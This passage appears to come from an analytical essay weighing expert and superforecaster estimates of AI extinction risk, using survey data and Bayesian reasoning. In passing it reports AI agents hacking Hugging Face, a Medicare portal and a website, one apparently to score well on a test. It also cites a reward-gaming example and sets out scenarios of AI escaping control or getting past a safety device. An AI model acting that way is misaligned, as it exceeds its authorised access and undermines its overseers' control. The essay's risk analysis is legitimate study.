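The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need physical abilities as well as thinking to do great damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also differed over how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

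The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below four out of ten. Many of the sceptics were therefore sceptical mainly about this century. One of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the label because they were also worried about AI.

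Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from more general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans has often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. The sceptics were also less willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, which Pinker distrusts too. Both starting points are reasonable, and in eight weeks of discussion neither side found a way to show that its own was the right one for AI.

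*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, came out two years after the experiment. No later extinction estimates from the same 22 people were found.

### The AI Impacts surveys

FRI chose those 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed much larger groups of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

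In surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. A quarter of the 2022 respondents said 0%, so Andreessen's zero was a fairly common answer among AI researchers that year, although some of them may have rounded down from a fraction of a percent.

No comparable share turned up for the other years, but the published figures limit how large it could be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one of the 2023 questions, which asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at most half can have answered below 1%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large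 numbers.

Alexander reports that in 2024 more than half gave at least 10%, which puts the median at 10% or more. The apparent rise may be mostly due to question wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment in several ways, and the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. If the 2024 figure comes from the wording that drew the highest answers in 2023, there may have been almost no change.

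The respondents also changed. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that AI Impacts kept nearly all its questions the same that year. But it recruited from six publication venues instead of two, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The surveys therefore track opinion in a changing field and can't show whether any particular sceptic has changed an estimate.

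Self-selection may also have biased the results. About one in six people invited in 2022 took part, and researchers worried about AI may have been keener to do so. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that most groups they compared responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. Selection can still have a large effect. When researchers put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk, the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median.

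The AI Impacts figures aren't directly comparable with FRI's. The 5% has no deadline and includes disempowerment, whereas the sceptics' 0.12% covers only the period to 2100 and mostly excludes disempowerment, so someone could honestly give both answers.

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while their typical estimate of the danger stayed at about 5%. They evidently didn't think that getting powerful AI sooner made disaster much more likely. The dates are not very reliable, though, because the same people gave 2116 as the date by which every occupation could be fully automated, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

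### What the forecasters missed

By 2025 some of the tournament's questions had answers. FRI scored 38 of the 172, and found that both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

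| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. But across the 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

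FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. This makes it hard to settle the argument by looking at track records, and is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using such records to judge extinction forecasts. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

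Benjamin Todd, a writer who also takes part in FRI's regular panel on AI, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts when he compared 18 months of predictions with what happened (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For instance, most forecasters on the panel expected AI to manage software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

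The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had also thought this unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's scoring is less systematic than FRI's, because he chose which predictions to discuss and some of his own were never formal forecasts. He also notes that most people were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. But he and FRI looked at different forecasts and both found that superforecasters had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so the pattern is probably real.

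The superforecasters have since shortened their timelines, and on at least one question they no longer give the latest dates. In the spring of 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

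### From faster progress to a higher risk

A forecaster who is badly wrong about AI's abilities can still be right about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If one person held all the group's median views and saw no existential danger from weaker AI, becoming certain that powerful AI would arrive by then would raise that person's overall risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12% divided by 0.9).

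An error about timing could matter more, because the sceptics expected most of the danger after 2100. They thought AI wouldn't displace humans as the main force in the world until about 2450, and they put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 30%. If a tenth of that was extinction, which is only a guess, the risk of extinction would be 3%. Spread evenly over the period, that would put about 0.2% before 2100, close to the estimate they gave. But if the progress of 2026 convinced them that AI would displace humans this century, much of the 3% might move into this century too, and their estimate for 2100 could rise above 1%.

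The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its panel on a related question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one on this scale could happen.

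The experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would. If the 2023 sceptics multiplied their 0.12% estimate by five, they would get 0.6%, which is still near zero. Anyone checking only whether the estimate was above or below 1% would miss this substantial change.

The superforecasters on the panel thought smaller disasters were likely, giving a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. They answered about six weeks before OpenAI announced that its agent had hacked Hugging Face.

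Their errors about AI could still be a reason to distrust their extinction estimates, if they made both sets of forecasts by assuming that the world changes slowly. They were clearly wrong to assume this about AI benchmarks. But the assumption is often a good one, and individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a simple rule of predicting no change. A sceptic who now gives the assumption less weight for AI should probably raise the extinction estimate somewhat, but the sceptics' doubts about AI's motives and their view that killing everyone would be difficult don't depend on it.

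## When an unchanged near-zero estimate is reasonable

A sceptic who starts at 0.01% needs much stronger evidence than Marcus did to reach 3%. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds, which are 1 to 9,999 at 0.01% and 1 to 99 at 1%. Reaching even 1% takes a Bayes factor of 9,999/99, or 101.

| New estimate | New odds | Bayes factor needed, starting from 0.01% | Independent pieces of evidence needed, if each has a factor of 2 |
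|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 101 | 7 |
| 3% | 3 to 97 | 309 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1,111 | 11 |

The last column makes these factors look less daunting. If someone suspects that a coin has two heads, each head doubles the odds that it does, so seven heads in a row multiply those odds by 128. Seven moderately worrying events could likewise raise an honest sceptic's estimate from 0.01% to about 1%, but only if the events are independent. OpenAI's agents broke into both Hugging Face and a German website in 2026. If poor security at OpenAI explains both break-ins, the second adds little evidence to the first.

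Andreessen's zero would stay at zero whatever multiplied it.

### What a sceptic should expect

Someone's possible later estimates must average out to their present one, as in the forecasters' example of a crux. This limits how likely a large rise can be. If p is the present estimate and q is a higher one:

chance of ever reaching q ≤ p ÷ q

If a person's estimate is 0.01%, the chance that it will ever reach 1% is therefore at most 1%. A 2% chance would by itself add 0.02% to the average, twice the present estimate. The same person should be at least 99.9% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%.

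An honest person who puts the risk at 0.01% expects to keep that estimate, but someone who ignores all evidence would keep it too. The honest sceptic has at least a 99% chance of staying below 1% and the stubborn one has a 100% chance, so one critic's unchanged estimate after three years hardly helps us tell which they are. A group is more informative. Out of a hundred people with well-founded estimates of 0.01%, we should expect no more than one ever to reach 1%. If ten did, either they had all met the same very surprising news or their estimates had been too low.

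The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to the sceptics in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, written soon after GPT-4 came out. He had noticed that many people became more worried whenever a better model appeared. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but people who already expected AI to improve about that fast should have been nearly as worried beforehand. One of his examples is a person who puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has endorsed the argument for it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise this person's estimate above 1%, that possibility alone puts the risk above one in a thousand, so the estimate should rise before the paper appears.

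Carlsmith also imagined a sceptic encountering GPT-6 and starting to feel "at-least-1-percent-y". GPT-6 has since arrived. Someone who thought in 2023 that a model that good was more likely than not shouldn't double their estimate of catastrophe because of it, since seeing something they gave a probability above one half can't double the probability of anything else. If their estimate has risen a hundredfold, either something else changed their mind or the old number never reflected what they expected.

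The rule restricts the size of a predictable change more than its direction. Carlsmith illustrates this with Katja Grace's example of a passenger on a river boat. The passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead and thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of dying is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger expects to see no sign, which would raise the chance of dying to 10%. But a passenger who jumps from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign has not been reasoning consistently. LeCun is in a similar position. Because he expects human-level AI, he could reasonably become slightly more worried as it gets closer and then relax once people have survived it.

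Carlsmith admits to a mistake of this kind. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant sort of AI would exist by then, which implies a risk of only about 8% if it did exist. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

A critic could object that fear is a bad guide to risk. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will panic on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today. Carlsmith accepts the example and considers the matter a judgement call, though he generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He also thinks that embarrassment and loyalty to one's own side do more to stop people changing their minds than respect for their earlier reasoning does. If so, famous critics find it especially hard to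 change their minds, because many people remember what they said.

### Three steps to extinction

Whether the events of 2026 should have changed a near-zero estimate depends on where its low value comes from. Suppose that a critic divides the risk into three steps. Highly capable AI arrives, it escapes human control for good, and everyone dies as a result. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the numbers are invented:

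0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that AI's progress convinces the critic that highly capable AI is almost certainly coming, but changes nothing else:

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045%

The total has risen by a factor of 4.5. This is a small effect for such a large surprise, since raising the probability that capable AI will arrive from 0.2 to 0.9 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 36. Even certainty about this first step would raise the total only to 0.05%. To get the total above 1% without changing the last step, this critic would have to raise the chance of a permanent escape from 1% to more than 22%.

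The mathematical results of 2026 bear mostly on the first step. A critic can say that a proof is evidence only of reasoning ability, not of a wish to escape or a means of killing anyone. That is true, but the worried side can answer that the steps aren't as separate as they look. If the critic gave escape only a 1% chance because AI seemed unable to carry out a long plan, the proofs undermine that estimate too. They undermine all three estimates if the critic reached them by assuming, as many superforecasters did, that the world changes slowly. Doubling the probabilities of the second and third steps as well would bring the total to 0.18%, or 18 times the original figure.

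The break-ins matter more for the second step. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Korman considers the danger mundane and thinks the laboratories are making it worse by worrying about "a coming machine god". Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), also rejects the doomers' conclusions while accepting that AI carries real risks.

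A more detailed version of the critic's case comes from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an AI to achieve many different goals.
- Many AIs would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

Only the last supports an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't follow from the others. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, he argues, an AI would disempower everyone for the sake of its task only if it cared astonishingly little about anything else. He grants that training often produces goals its designers didn't intend. For example, one system, rewarded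 for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples fall far short of the extreme indifference the argument requires, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

Thorstad's distinction is useful, and the break-ins don't refute it, because an agent that hacks a company to do well in a test has pursued access to computers, not control of humanity. But they do weaken one of his supporting arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A model that knows what people want may still not act on it in the middle of a task, which is also a problem for Ng's similar argument.

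It's hard to say how far the incidents should raise the chance of a permanent escape, because in every known case people found out and regained control. If a critic who already accepts that capable AI is coming raises the second step from 1% to 2%, the total becomes 0.09%. At 5%, it becomes about 0.23%. On these numbers, an honest critic could have raised the estimate more than twentyfold since 2023 and still called the risk near zero in December 2026.

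The incidents could even reduce the risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety device stops it, nobody is very alarmed, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They conclude that a frightening accident can sometimes help people survive by persuading them to ban more powerful systems. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came after such accidents, so a critic could accept that AI is harder to contain than it seemed but also expect people to be more careful.

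### Is 0.01% too certain?

Many people's first reaction to LeCun's figure is that nobody can be 99.99% sure of anything about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into mathematics, using fears about particle accelerators as their test case. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving the chance of it if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

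P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the true figure is just over one in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the report is flawed. Such flaws are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

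For a critic who argues that AI can't cause extinction at all, only the second half of the formula is left. Suppose this critic would put the risk at 10% if the argument is wrong. To reach an overall estimate of 0.01%, the critic must be 99.9% sure that the argument is right. That would be remarkable confidence in a claim about machines that nobody has built. At 95% confidence, which is still high, the overall risk is 0.5%.

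Doubt about the argument for a near-zero estimate is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it. There is hardly any room below the estimate, so almost any error would mean that the true risk is higher.

A better defence is to have several independent arguments. If a critic has three, each with a 95% chance of ruling out extinction on its own, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 8,000. If the risk of extinction would then be 10%, the total risk is about 0.001%. But independence is hard to achieve. LeCun relies on guardrails, sandboxes and off switches, and the same careless company could get all of them wrong.

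A similar calculation by Cappelen and colleagues happens to produce LeCun's 0.01%. They describe four ways humanity could survive: scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, humanity may ban it, it may have goals that let people live, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that doesn't. Someone who gives each of these a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones fail will put the risk at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. At 50% each, the risk is 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% figures are overconfident and the risk is at least 5%.

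LeCun can't use all four, because he says that machines will outsmart people and argues against slowing development. If he gives each of the last two a 90% chance of working, the risk is 1%, and he would need 99% for each to get back to 0.01%. But Cappelen and colleagues are looking thousands of years ahead, and they count a drastic fall in population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, as a failure to survive. A critic concerned only with extinction can add another safeguard, that people are hard to kill, and giving it 90% would lower the 1% risk to 0.1%.

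Pinker gives the usual reply to the charge of overconfidence, which is that a long chain of speculation deserves a tiny probability. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complains that the argument for doom "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". But someone who is simply ignorant about a step should put its probability nearer to one half than to zero, and if every step has even odds, it takes 14 of them to bring the combined probability below 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe doom as a series of things that must all go wrong, so both sides agree that the probabilities multiply but disagree about how large they are.

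A tiny probability estimate can be reasonable. Carlsmith imagines someone demanding the probability that the next president will be a potato, then mocking the person who wavers between one in 10⁴⁰ and one in 10⁵⁰. People can be extremely confident that this won't happen without a theory to explain why. He thinks AI is a very different case, and one difference is that distinguished experts are warning about it. Hinton puts the risk from AI at 10–20%. If LeCun gave even a 1% chance that Hinton's lower figure was right, that alone would contribute 0.1 percentage points to his own estimate, ten times the 0.01% people attribute to him.

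To stay at 0.01%, he would have to give Hinton less than one chance in a thousand of being right, on a question that neither of them can test. He could answer that he has known Hinton for decades, has heard his reasons and is sure they are wrong, and people do sometimes see a colleague's mistake clearly. But an estimate of a few tenths of a percent is much easier to defend, because it lets a critic allow for being wrong and still expect humanity to be fine.

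### Who profits from which answer

If the arguments don't justify such certainty, money may explain it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, looked for signs of this on X after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine types of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts of each type spiked immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping group with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. The group included Andreessen's firm, which also funds some of the political advocacy.

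This is good evidence that people with a financial interest helped to spread the dismissals. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because sincere critics would also have posted more during the week of widespread argument about extinction. Johnston found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of sceptics have ties to the industry. He also names several frequent posters with no known ties, and acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting the opposite message.

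Other writers accuse the laboratories of exaggerating the danger. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She argues that talk of extinction lets the companies avoid addressing the harms they are already causing, whatever their leaders privately believe. She adds that the same people would probably profit from investment in both AI and AI safety. But she also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which does not fit well with the theory that such warnings attract investors.

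Alexander considers all versions of this accusation clearly false. He points to worried researchers outside the companies, and to people such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he was talking about the danger of an arms race between developers and hoping to get them to cooperate.

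That history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell Anthropic's products, but Anthropic could still make commercial use of it. A company can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that the belief impresses customers or supports rules that suit it. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, isn't a neutral judge either, and his evidence about Amodei doesn't show that every other executive is sincere.

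Even if we could prove that someone had a motive to misstate the risk, we would learn little about its size. If an investor would call the danger zero whether or not it was, the remark has a Bayes factor of 1, and listeners should neither raise nor lower their estimates because of it. The same applies to an executive who would warn of extinction in any case. Even if investors are playing the danger down and laboratories are playing it up, the real probability could be almost anything.

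Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, like Coxon's early departure, suggests sincerity, but there are sincere people on the other side too. Pinker and Narayanan work at universities, and neither man's job depends on AI companies prospering. To judge which side is right, a reader can ignore their finances and check the steps in their arguments.
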